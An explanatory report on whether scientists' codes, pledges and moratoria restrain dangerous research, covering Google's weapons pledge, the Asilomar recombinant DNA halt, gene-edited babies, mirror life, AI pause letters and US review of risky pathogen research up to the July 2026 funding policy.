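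*What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers, 2011), the most closely described of these studies, followed four doctoral researchers in the Netherlands and the United States for 12 weeks each. Its comparison group was small, with four others who were only interviewed at the start and end. At a meeting, Schuurbiers told one group that he had seen people handle a toxic chemical in protective gloves and then open cupboards without taking the gloves off. An argument followed, and within days several people were wearing lab coats again, which the safety regulations had not achieved. One had been afraid of raising eyebrows, but put on a coat after seeing a colleague in one.

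Schuurbiers also discussed the misuse of synthetic biology with two of the four. The researchers regularly ordered synthetic genes but did not connect their work with the public debate about making organisms from scratch. After thinking about where synthetic biology might be in 20 years, one suggested that it might need extra regulation.

These changes in practice are real but small. Lab coats and waste disposal are ordinary safety matters, and none of the cases involved a researcher dropping an experiment because someone might misuse the result. The visitors also judged the effects of their own visits. Some changes faded, and one laboratory director thought the only ones that lasted were connected with what the student already wanted from the research.

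Newer work has not settled the question. In *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026) held weekly exercises with five early-career scientists in Germany, four of whom finished. One scientist, who had counted only project partners and companies as stakeholders, came to include the general public. The scientists' awareness and attitudes changed more than their behaviour. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* describes ethicists joining teams that build AI for health care. However, after three years as the in-house social scientist at an American facility, Viseu (2015) warned in *Caring for Nanotechnology* that the results of such arrangements remained understudied.

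The method also takes a lot of time. Schuurbiers spent 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory for 12 weeks to work with two researchers, or about 50 to 70 hours per researcher. The visitor's position is awkward too. Smolka, Fisher and Hausstein observe in *From Affect to Action* that scientists tend to treat the visitor either as a hostile outsider or as an insider who has been won over.

### Google's pledge on weapons

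In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI under a programme called Project Maven. Thousands signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. In early June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. A few days later it published a set of AI principles, which included promises not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

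The pledge seems to have had some effect at first. That October, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been the deciding factor.

The wording of Google's principles left plenty of room for military contracts. They ruled out technology whose "principal purpose" was to injure people, and a general cloud service has no such purpose, even if an army uses it. In 2022 the company won a share of a later Pentagon cloud contract. In 2024 nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, signed a letter arguing that military work broke the principles. The employees could cite the principles to their managers, but had no tribunal to appeal to.

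In February 2025 Google removed the promises on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and James Manyika, another Google executive, explained the change in a blog post. They said there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Hassabis had signed the Asilomar principles eight years earlier. Five months after the change, the Defense Department awarded Google one of four AI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

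Google had faced no penalty for changing its position. It also gave up Maven in 2018 before it published the principles, which suggests that the employees had more influence than the code. There is little sign that the pledge reduced military use of AI. Other contractors took over the work on Maven, as one would expect when many companies can do the job and only one declines.

### The robot makers' pledge

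In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to look for technical features that would make their robots harder to misuse. They said they did not object to existing military technology.

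None of the six companies appears to have sold an armed robot since. But they mostly sold machines for research, warehouses and industrial inspection, so they probably gave up little by making the promise. Ghost Robotics, an American company that sells four-legged robots to armed forces, did not sign. A year earlier, a weapons maker had shown one of Ghost Robotics' robots carrying a rifle.

Customers have been a bigger problem than the companies themselves. In May 2024, Chinese troops exercising in Cambodia displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back. It looked like a model made by Unitree, a Chinese company that has said it does not sell to the military. The robot could be Unitree's even if that is true, because the company sells small robot dogs to the public for a few thousand dollars and cannot control what people attach to them.

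Boston Dynamics has somewhat more control. Its terms of sale forbid customers to use its robots to harm or intimidate people, and it can refuse to service a machine whose owner breaks those terms. Such a contract lets the company enforce its public promise against buyers, though nobody outside the company can make it do so.

### Should codes stand alone?

One objection to relying on codes is that even a conscientious scientist is badly placed to judge her own work. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus able to kill vaccinated mice. The main worry about publishing was that someone might do the same to smallpox. How serious that risk was depended on whether anyone outside the two official stores had the smallpox virus, and information about that was secret. Although a code could not have supplied this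 information, it could have required the researchers to consult a committee with access to it.

On this view, a code is useful as one part of a system. The National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018) lists codes alongside laws, grant conditions, review committees and journal policies, which apply at different stages of a project. A funder can require grant recipients to follow a code's advice without waiting for new legislation.

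The history of medical experiments supports this argument. In 1947 the judges at Nuremberg set out a code that made voluntary consent essential. The US Public Health Service nevertheless kept withholding treatment from Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, until a newspaper exposed the study in 1972. Two years later Congress required review boards at institutions seeking federal money for research on people. After that, investigators who failed to get consent could lose their funding.

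Defenders of codes can cite the same history. By the time Congress acted, doctors and lawyers had been discussing consent for 25 years, and the new boards had a principle to apply. Something similar may be happening in robotics. The six robot makers asked policymakers to prohibit misuse of their machines, and in 2023 Boston Dynamics backed a Massachusetts bill to ban armed robots, with exceptions for the military. The legislature did not pass it that session.

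However, a code can delay a law if legislators think the problem is already under control. Whether it does depends largely on whether the people who wrote the code want a law to follow. Boston Dynamics had reason to want one, because it had already given up arming robots and a law would bind its competitors too. By contrast, 82% of the life scientists in the 2007 survey wanted a code, but only 26% thought dual-use research needed more federal oversight.

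## Do research moratoria hold?

A moratorium is more demanding than a code of ethics because scientists have to stop a particular kind of work, rather than just think about its dangers. It is also easier to judge, because the test is whether they stopped.

In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, and there is no record of anyone breaking the agreement. In 2015 leading biologists discouraged editing human embryos to make babies, but a Chinese scientist did it three years later. In 2023 AI companies ignored a call to stop training more powerful models. A halt on mirror life has held since 2024, but nobody yet knows how to make such organisms.

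### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The experiment would have used recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. SV40 could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and a biologist who heard of the plan telephoned Berg to object. Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Berg dismissed the objection at first but dropped the experiment a few months later.

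Berg's restraint did not stop others. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how John Morrow, another of Berg's students, helped Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to put frog DNA into *E. coli* in 1973. Berg found out only afterwards, and his laboratory lost the credit for being first.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg and ten others, including Baltimore, Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would attach genes from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to pieces of DNA that copy themselves and might spread among the bacteria in people's bodies. The signatories admitted that they had little evidence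 of danger. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

The halt seems to have held. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that it was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same phrase, so it may not be independent evidence. Some direct evidence comes from Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, who wrote to the signatories that he would stop experiments he had already begun. But nobody inspected any laboratories, and the claim can cover only open research, because the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme was then turning to genetic engineering.

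The halt was also short. In February 1975 about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and voted overwhelmingly to end it after seven months. In its place they proposed precautions that increased with the risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
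|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Also restricted entry, no pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | Also gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, and weakened bacteria |
| High | Also air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste, and thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

Scientists could now put animal virus genes into bacteria under moderate containment, although the 1974 letter had ruled this out. A few experiments remained off limits, including any with toxin genes or with DNA from highly dangerous germs.

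The weakened bacteria were the conference's best idea, because bacteria that cannot live outside the laboratory are much less dangerous if a careless worker lets them escape. The NIH later required one grade of bacteria to have a survival rate of about one in 100 million. If someone spilled a flask containing 10 billion of them, about 100 would survive.

Fear of outside control helped the scientists agree. On the third evening, lawyers told them about negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might write their rules. The next day only four or five people voted against the organisers' statement, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the letter calling for the halt.

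The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Full guidelines followed in 1976. The NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its support, so within two years restrictions that began as a voluntary halt had become a condition of funding. Members of Congress proposed laws, but none passed. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in late 1978 as evidence of safety accumulated. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, contains a draft policy to replace them.

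Berg later accepted that the scientists who had seen no danger in the experiments were right. The moratorium therefore changed what laboratories did but probably prevented no harm. It was still a reasonable precaution, because nobody could be sure in 1974 that the experiments were safe, and a delay of only seven months gave scientists a chance to find out.

Compliance became harder once there was money to be made. In early 1977 a UCSF researcher trying to clone the rat gene for insulin used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. According to Yi, the researcher's colleagues discovered the mistake but kept working with the results for weeks before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists racing to clone the gene "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

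Boyer's company, Genentech, avoided the strictest rules by building an insulin gene from scratch instead of copying a natural one. This also reduced the danger the rules were meant to control, since an artificial gene cannot bring an unknown virus with it.

### What the Asilomar conference left out

David Baltimore, who opened the conference, excluded weapons and the genetic engineering of people from the discussion. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but he wanted to talk about eugenics and who should control research, and they did not invite him. Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was also absent, and Cobb thinks the discussion was poorer for it. Science for the People, a campaign group, asked the conference to continue the moratorium until the public had a say, but the conference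 did not formally discuss the request.

Most participants also did not know that Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the halt was in force. Berg knew, and worried that publicity would distract people from safety.

The political scientist Shobita Parthasarathy argues in *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (Ford School of Public Policy) that the Asilomar conference encouraged the idea that only scientists should guide the rules, and that physical danger should be their main concern. The participants did not foresee later disputes in the Global South over genetically modified crops, including over who owned the patents. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the conference's real legacy is scientists governing themselves, rather than any particular rule.

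Berg replied that engineering people was still far in the future, while the experiments were about to happen, and that the conference lasted only a few days. This is a fair defence of the agenda, and its narrowness probably helped, because scientists can settle how likely a bacterium is to survive in a sewer but not whether parents should choose their children's genes. Berg doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes in which people had financial interests or religious objections. Some of the same scientists still had to deal with the excluded question 40 years later.

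### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. CRISPR made this far easier. In January 2015 a group including Berg and Baltimore met in Napa, California, and in April they published what Hurlbut (2015) describes in *Limits of Responsibility* as a call for a worldwide moratorium. *Trust in Science* notes that they presented Asilomar as the start of the same discussion. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that the human genome does not belong to scientists, so they should not settle its future among themselves.

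The Napa group strongly discouraged attempts to make gene-edited babies but could not prevent them. In December 2015 an international summit called such attempts irresponsible until they were safe and had broad public support. In 2017 the US National Academies were more permissive, concluding that trials might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born the next year. Chinese health regulations had forbidden such work since 2003 but carried weak penalties, and a court later found that He's team had forged the ethics approval. Several American scientists had known of his plans. Some advised him not to go ahead, but none made the plans public, although this was the sort of violation that Joy wanted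 scientists to report.

He needed a fertility clinic, willing couples and materials that many laboratories can order, and did not depend on a single funder or supplier as the gene-splicing researchers of 1974 had.

The Chinese authorities punished He Jiankui after the fact, charging him with illegal medical practice, and he spent three years in prison, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. The court fined him three million yuan. Since March 2021, China's criminal law has specifically covered implanting edited embryos, with prison sentences of up to seven years.

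No further births of gene-edited children have come to light. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to implant edited embryos, but Russia's health ministry called this premature, and there is no sign that he went ahead. The threat of prison may be deterring people. But a secret birth would be hard to detect because an edited child looks like any other, and He Jiankui was caught only because he wanted credit for his work.

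In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on editing the human germline, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). Their members mostly try to treat existing patients without affecting the patients' descendants, so a moratorium would barely restrict their work and might spare them another scandal. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* reports that the call has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures.

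*Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing* (Flinn, 2025) describes such editing as already banned in the United States, across Europe and in much of the world. The American ban stays in force only if Congress renews a budget provision each year. The provision forbids the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but companies can still edit embryos in the laboratory with private money.

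Several companies have tried to develop embryo editing. In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco company, raised about $30 million to study whether it could be made safe. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio planned to create edited babies, but both soon closed because of money problems and internal conflict, as the Center for Genetics and Society records. In November 2025, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the three organisations' call for a moratorium and rejected claims that the technology was ready. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, August 2026) made the case again, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unsettled ethical questions.

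The companies have not given up. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, now runs Origin Genomics in New York, which is testing its methods on cells. The company hopes to show that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). This points to a difficulty with any halt that lasts "until it is safe", because a company can present its research as a way of meeting that condition.

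### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, but living things use only one form of each. Natural proteins, for example, are made from left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each molecule. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it.

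In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies. They recommended that nobody make one unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the work. They thought making one was at least a decade away. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell herself and stopped.

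Few scientists have defended making a mirror organism, though some doubt that one could find enough food to spread. The main dispute is over the steps that lead up to it. Mirror-image proteins could make good medicines because the body is slow to break them down. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could make them cheaply, but it would be a major step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who works on mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms were still remote and that restricting the molecules would sacrifice useful research. At meetings in California, Paris and Manchester that year, scientists broadly agreed not to create mirror organisms but did not agree on which earlier step should be the last one allowed.

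The US government has since backed the halt with funding restrictions. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, bars federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous, and a footnote lists the "creation of mirror organisms" as an example. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Institutions must also report any such research they do with non-federal money.

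The ban has large gaps. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would need a new law. Computer modelling remains legal in most cases. The policy gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to write their detailed rules. It does not mention mirror ribosomes, so researchers would have to guess whether the ban covers building one. Even some scientists who favour tighter control found the policy's wording vague, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

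### Calls to pause AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

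Neither the companies nor the governments did what the letter asked. In May Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month he registered a new AI company, xAI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so OpenAI may have complied for a while without changing its plans. Nobody could measure whether a model was "more powerful than GPT-4" until after training it, so even a willing company would have had trouble knowing when to stop.

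In October 2025 the institute called instead for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, but none of the heads of the leading AI companies did. The companies have not adopted the ban, though some have paused particular training runs for their own reasons.

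Like the halt on mirror life, the proposed halt on superintelligence would have stopped people from making something that did not yet exist. But no company was planning to sell mirror bacteria, whereas several were openly trying to build superintelligence, including Meta, which had named a laboratory after it that summer.

### Why some halts held

| | Recombinant DNA | Heritable editing | Mirror life | AI |
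|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who called the halt | Eleven scientists, several doing the work | Biologists and ethicists, then gene-therapy groups | 38 scientists, some in related work | A non-profit and many researchers, but no leading company |
| Who could do the work | Several laboratories, soon many more | Many clinics, with a gene-editing expert | Nobody yet | A handful of companies in 2023 |
| Who enforced it | Colleagues, then the NIH | National governments, unevenly | US funding agencies, from 2026 | Nobody |
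| Did it hold? | Apparently, for seven months | No, though only three births are public | So far, without a real test | No |
| What followed | Safety rules tied to funding | Prison terms in China; new companies | A US funding ban | Companies trained stronger models |

A moratorium can fail even when only a few groups are able to do the research. Perhaps five companies could have trained a model more powerful than GPT-4 in 2023, but they had little intention of pausing.

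How much people give up by stopping seems to matter more. The recombinant DNA researchers put off some experiments for a few months, could do others in the meantime, and knew a meeting would soon review the halt. Most biologists lose nothing by not making mirror bacteria. An AI company that stopped alone could have lost customers, investors and staff to its rivals. Embryo editing falls in between, because most scientists did not want to do it but one hoped it would make him famous.

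Enforcement probably helped too, though mostly after the halt. The NIH had no rules on recombinant DNA in 1974, but researchers knew that it funded their work and might soon write some. He Jiankui faced a serious penalty only after the gene-edited children were born.

Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. Only three of the halts have been tested, because nobody could have broken the one on mirror life. If someone compared those three on eight irrelevant features, each equally likely to be present or absent, there would be a 66% chance that at least one feature was present in the halt that held and absent from the two that failed. More cases would help, such as the virologists' pause on some bird flu experiments in 2012 and the US freeze on funding for similar work in 2014. But halts that were agreed quietly and never broken may have left no record.

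Berg gave up his recombinant DNA experiment in 1971, but other scientists carried on and his laboratory lost its lead. In 1974 he and his competitors stopped together, so none of them had to fear losing ground to the others. This suggests that scientists will hold back more readily if their rivals have promised to do the same, though the comparison is imperfect because the later halt also had more publicity and a likely regulator behind it.

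## What do review boards for dangerous biology catch?

A review board judges projects one at a time and can let most continue, whereas a moratorium stops a whole kind of experiment. The United States has added several layers of review for biology since the 1970s. The most specialised one, for experiments that might create a pandemic virus, examined only four projects between 2017 and 2024. Two continued after changes, one went ahead without its riskiest part, and one received no funding. The reviewers saw only what a funding agency sent them, so nobody knows how many dangerous projects they missed. In July 2026 the government announced a ban on funding the most dangerous experiments, but agencies do not appear to have published the detailed rules yet.

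Most of the available figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The table draws mainly on two of its reports, *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) and *High Risk Research* (2026).

| Arrangement | Research covered | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety committees, from 1976 | Genetic engineering at institutions with NIH money | No national count of changes or refusals |
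| Dual-use policies, 2012 and 2014 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 germs and toxins | The NIH supported 200 to 300 projects a year with the listed germs; no regular public count of those changed or refused |
| Funding pause, 2014 to 2017 | Experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious | 21 projects affected |
| Review framework, 2017 | Experiments expected to create or use an enhanced pandemic germ | Four projects reviewed: three changed, one unfunded |
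| Combined policy, 2024 | Both earlier categories, with more germs | None |

### Biosafety committees

The NIH guidelines that followed the Asilomar conference require a biosafety committee at every institution that receives NIH money for genetic engineering. A committee has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. A researcher explains which organism she wants to alter and how, and the committee decides what precautions she needs. The guidelines have four levels of containment, as the Asilomar plan did. At level 4, the strictest, staff may wear suits with their own air supply.

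Committee members know the laboratories well, but they are judging colleagues whose grants help fund the institution. Local oversight can also fail without anyone outside noticing. In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a serious bacterial disease, after cleaning a chamber in which researchers exposed mice to the bacterium. Federal rules required the university to report the infection, but it did so only in April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, had asked for its records. The government suspended the university's work with the most dangerous germs, and the university later paid $1 million. Since June 2025 the NIH has required committees to post their meeting minutes online, which should make such outside checks easier.

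Biosafety committees also concentrated on accidents. They had no duty to consider whether someone might misuse research, such as the method used to make the Australian mousepox virus.

### The Fink report and a national board

In 2004 the National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after Gerald Fink, the geneticist who led the work. It listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making a vaccine ineffective or a germ more contagious. The report recommended that biosafety committees review these experiments before they began, and that a national board advise the government on difficult cases.

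The government created the board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), almost at once. It could advise but could not stop an experiment or a publication. In 2005 it reviewed the paper on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus and unanimously supported publishing it.

The other half of Fink's plan took much longer. Universities had no federal duty to screen experiments for misuse until 2015, so a dangerous project could get funding, finish and reach a journal before anyone asked the national board about it, as happened in 2011.

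### The bird flu experiments

The H5N1 bird flu virus seldom infects people and does not spread easily between them, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by the NIH, wanted to know whether it could start a pandemic. Each altered an H5 virus until it could travel through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do.

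In December 2011 the NSABB advised the two teams to publish their conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The next month 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they extended the halt to about a year to give governments time to consider new rules. The halt appears to have held, and, as in 1974, rival researchers stopped together.

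The NSABB reversed its position in March 2012, after seeing revised papers and hearing more about the benefits. It supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full that spring and summer. The Dutch government had more power over Fouchier than the American board did, because it treated sending his manuscript to an American journal as an export that needed a licence. He applied for one under protest and got it.

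Scientists still disagree about whether the experiments were worthwhile. Critics accused the teams of creating a super flu, according to the North Carolina radio station WFDD (2023). Supporters could argue that the papers identified mutations to look for when monitoring wild bird flu. The review delayed two papers by a few months, but it did nothing about the danger of an accident because the viruses already existed when it began.

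### A list of germs, then a pause

The government responded by looking for dangerous projects earlier. In March 2012 it told funding agencies to search their grants for seven kinds of experiment, much like Fink's, on any of 15 germs and toxins. A companion policy in 2014 gave universities the same job. A researcher using a listed germ had to notify a review committee. If the committee decided the work was dual use research of concern (DURC), the university had to write a plan to reduce the risk and get the funder to approve it.

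A list is easy to apply, because scientists know whether they have the Ebola virus. But it misses any germ that isn't on it. The list of 15 included H5N1 but not the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, or their relatives in bats.

Two mistakes at federal laboratories in 2014 drew attention back to accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent colleagues live anthrax bacteria that they thought were dead, and workers at a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. The mistakes made it harder to trust that careful staff and secure laboratories would never let an altered flu virus escape, though neither involved gain-of-function research. That October the government stopped funding experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) later allowed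 several of the 21 affected projects to continue.

During the pause, the NSABB concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra review. It recommended reviewing that research regardless of who funded it, but the review the government adopted in 2017 covered only federally funded research.

### Four projects in seven years

Under the 2017 framework, a funding agency decided whether a proposal was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". If so, it sent the proposal to a review group at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The group judged it against eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could cope with an accident. The agency did not have to follow the group's advice.

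The first two projects were bird flu studies that the 2014 pause had interrupted. The group suggested changes to make them safer and more useful, found no safer way to answer the same questions, and let them continue. The third came from a network of flu research centres in 2019. GAO found that the group would have accepted it with extra precautions, but the NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced virus. The fourth, in 2024, mainly involved enhanced germs and was not funded, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a list kept by ASPR, the HHS agency that coordinated the reviews.

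Reviewers clearly changed what scientists did in these cases, but it is harder to tell whether four was the right number. Lyric Jorgenson, an NIH official, told WFDD that very few proposals involve this kind of work. But GAO found that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert thought it could mean more likely than not, while others might take it to mean certain. Officials at HHS and the CDC agreed the phrase was open to interpretation. NIH officials called it clear, though the NIH's infectious disease institute had written extra guidance telling its staff to refer doubtful cases. Every referral up to September 2022 came from that institute.

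Two projects that never reached the group show how much depended on the definition. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. NIH officials decided the work needed no special review because nobody had shown that those viruses infected people, but they told EcoHealth to report immediately if an altered virus grew much faster than the original. In 2021 the NIH said mice given an altered virus had become sicker than those given the original and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. In January 2025 HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years. The altered viruses in those experiments were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have been its source.

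In the other project, at Boston University in 2022, researchers gave the original COVID-19 virus the spike protein of Omicron, a milder variant. The combination killed eight of ten mice, whereas Omicron killed none and the original killed all of them. It was therefore an enhancement compared with Omicron but not with the original. The university's biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the experiment, but no federal reviewer had seen it.

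*GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research* (Fera, 2023) noted that the HHS inspector general had separately told the NIH to improve its oversight. GAO recommended that HHS define the key phrase and explain who sat on the review group and how it reached decisions. HHS had kept the members anonymous, partly because staff had received threats. According to GAO, HHS had not carried out either recommendation by December 2025.

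The published counts may also understate what review achieves. Under the NIH institute's procedures, researchers whose proposal needed a special review could drop the dangerous part instead, which would not be counted as a refusal. However, FDA officials told GAO that their agency had not rejected any pathogen project because of its risks. Without figures for withdrawn and rewritten proposals, we can't tell how often review changes what researchers do.

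### The short life of the 2024 policy

In May 2024 the White House merged the DURC policies with the 2017 framework and extended them to many more germs. Researchers and universities now had to identify risky work themselves. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described the new policy as narrower than a proposal from the year before. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, had opposed such a proposal in *Let the Experts Shape U.S. Biotech Regulations*, arguing that it would hold back research on infectious diseases, but she was "cautiously optimistic" about the final version. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) also quoted a scientist who complained that the government would still tell the public too little about the projects it evaluated.

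The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it and to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. The NIH then suspended the projects it had flagged. New rules were due within a few months, but Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported in September that officials had missed the deadlines. The government issued the rules in July 2026.

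### What the July 2026 policy forbids

The 2026 policy applies to anything biological that can cause disease or other serious damage, not just to a list of germs. It bars federal money for research that aims at, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes.

| Forbidden outcome | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Making an agent more harmful | A flu virus that causes worse pneumonia |
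| Weakening immunity or a vaccine against it | A measles virus that infects vaccinated people |
| Making it resist treatment or escape detection | A plague bacterium that survives the usual antibiotics |
| Making it hardier, more contagious or easier to spread | A bird flu virus that travels through the air between mammals |
| Changing which species or tissues it infects | A bat virus that gains the ability to infect people |
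| Making people, animals or plants more vulnerable to it | A treatment that leaves cattle less able to fight off an infection |
| Creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent | The 1918 flu virus |

The ban applies to research with one of these outcomes only if the research could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or a disease that closes export markets to farmers. Without this condition, the ban could cover harmless laboratory bacteria, which biologists routinely give a gene for antibiotic resistance so that they can pick out the cells they have altered.

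Research that only "could potentially" have one of the seven outcomes is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. It can still get federal money, but only after a review to make sure it does not cross into the forbidden category.

Suppose a virologist wants to learn how an animal virus might adapt to people. Before applying for funding, she must state in writing whether her project falls into either category. If it might, she and a review body at her university make a first assessment of the risks and benefits. That body must have at least five members with relevant knowledge and no conflict of interest. A university official then certifies that the application is truthful.

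If an agency wants to fund the project, the virologist and the review body write a fuller assessment and a plan for changing the experiment to keep it within the rules. A single federal board reviews both, normally within 90 days, or within 30 for an emergency or an urgent national security matter. The board must name its members and publish an annual report, which partly addresses GAO's complaints about the anonymous HHS group. The board advises the funding agency, which makes the decision.

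After the virologist gets the money, her university must check the project at least once a year. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, she has to stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

The government may treat one researcher's violation as her university's, which could bar the whole university from funding for up to five years. Agencies must also add a term to their grants making compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. This term exposes grant recipients to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly made a false claim. A whistleblower who brings the case can receive a share, so this law might pay scientists for reporting dangerous work, which Joy expected them to do at great personal sacrifice.

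### Auditing the researchers' statements

If a researcher declares in her first written statement that her project falls into neither category, the project may never reach the federal board. The U.S. Government policy therefore lets the board audit up to 25% of these statements at random each year.

Suppose a researcher makes one false statement a year for three years, and the board audits the full 25% each year. If the yearly selections are independent, the probability that none of the three is audited is 0.75³, or about 0.42. The policy sets no minimum, so the actual audit rate could be far lower.

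| Share audited each year | One false statement escapes | All three escape | All ten escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 42% | 6% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 2% | 98% | 94% | 82% |

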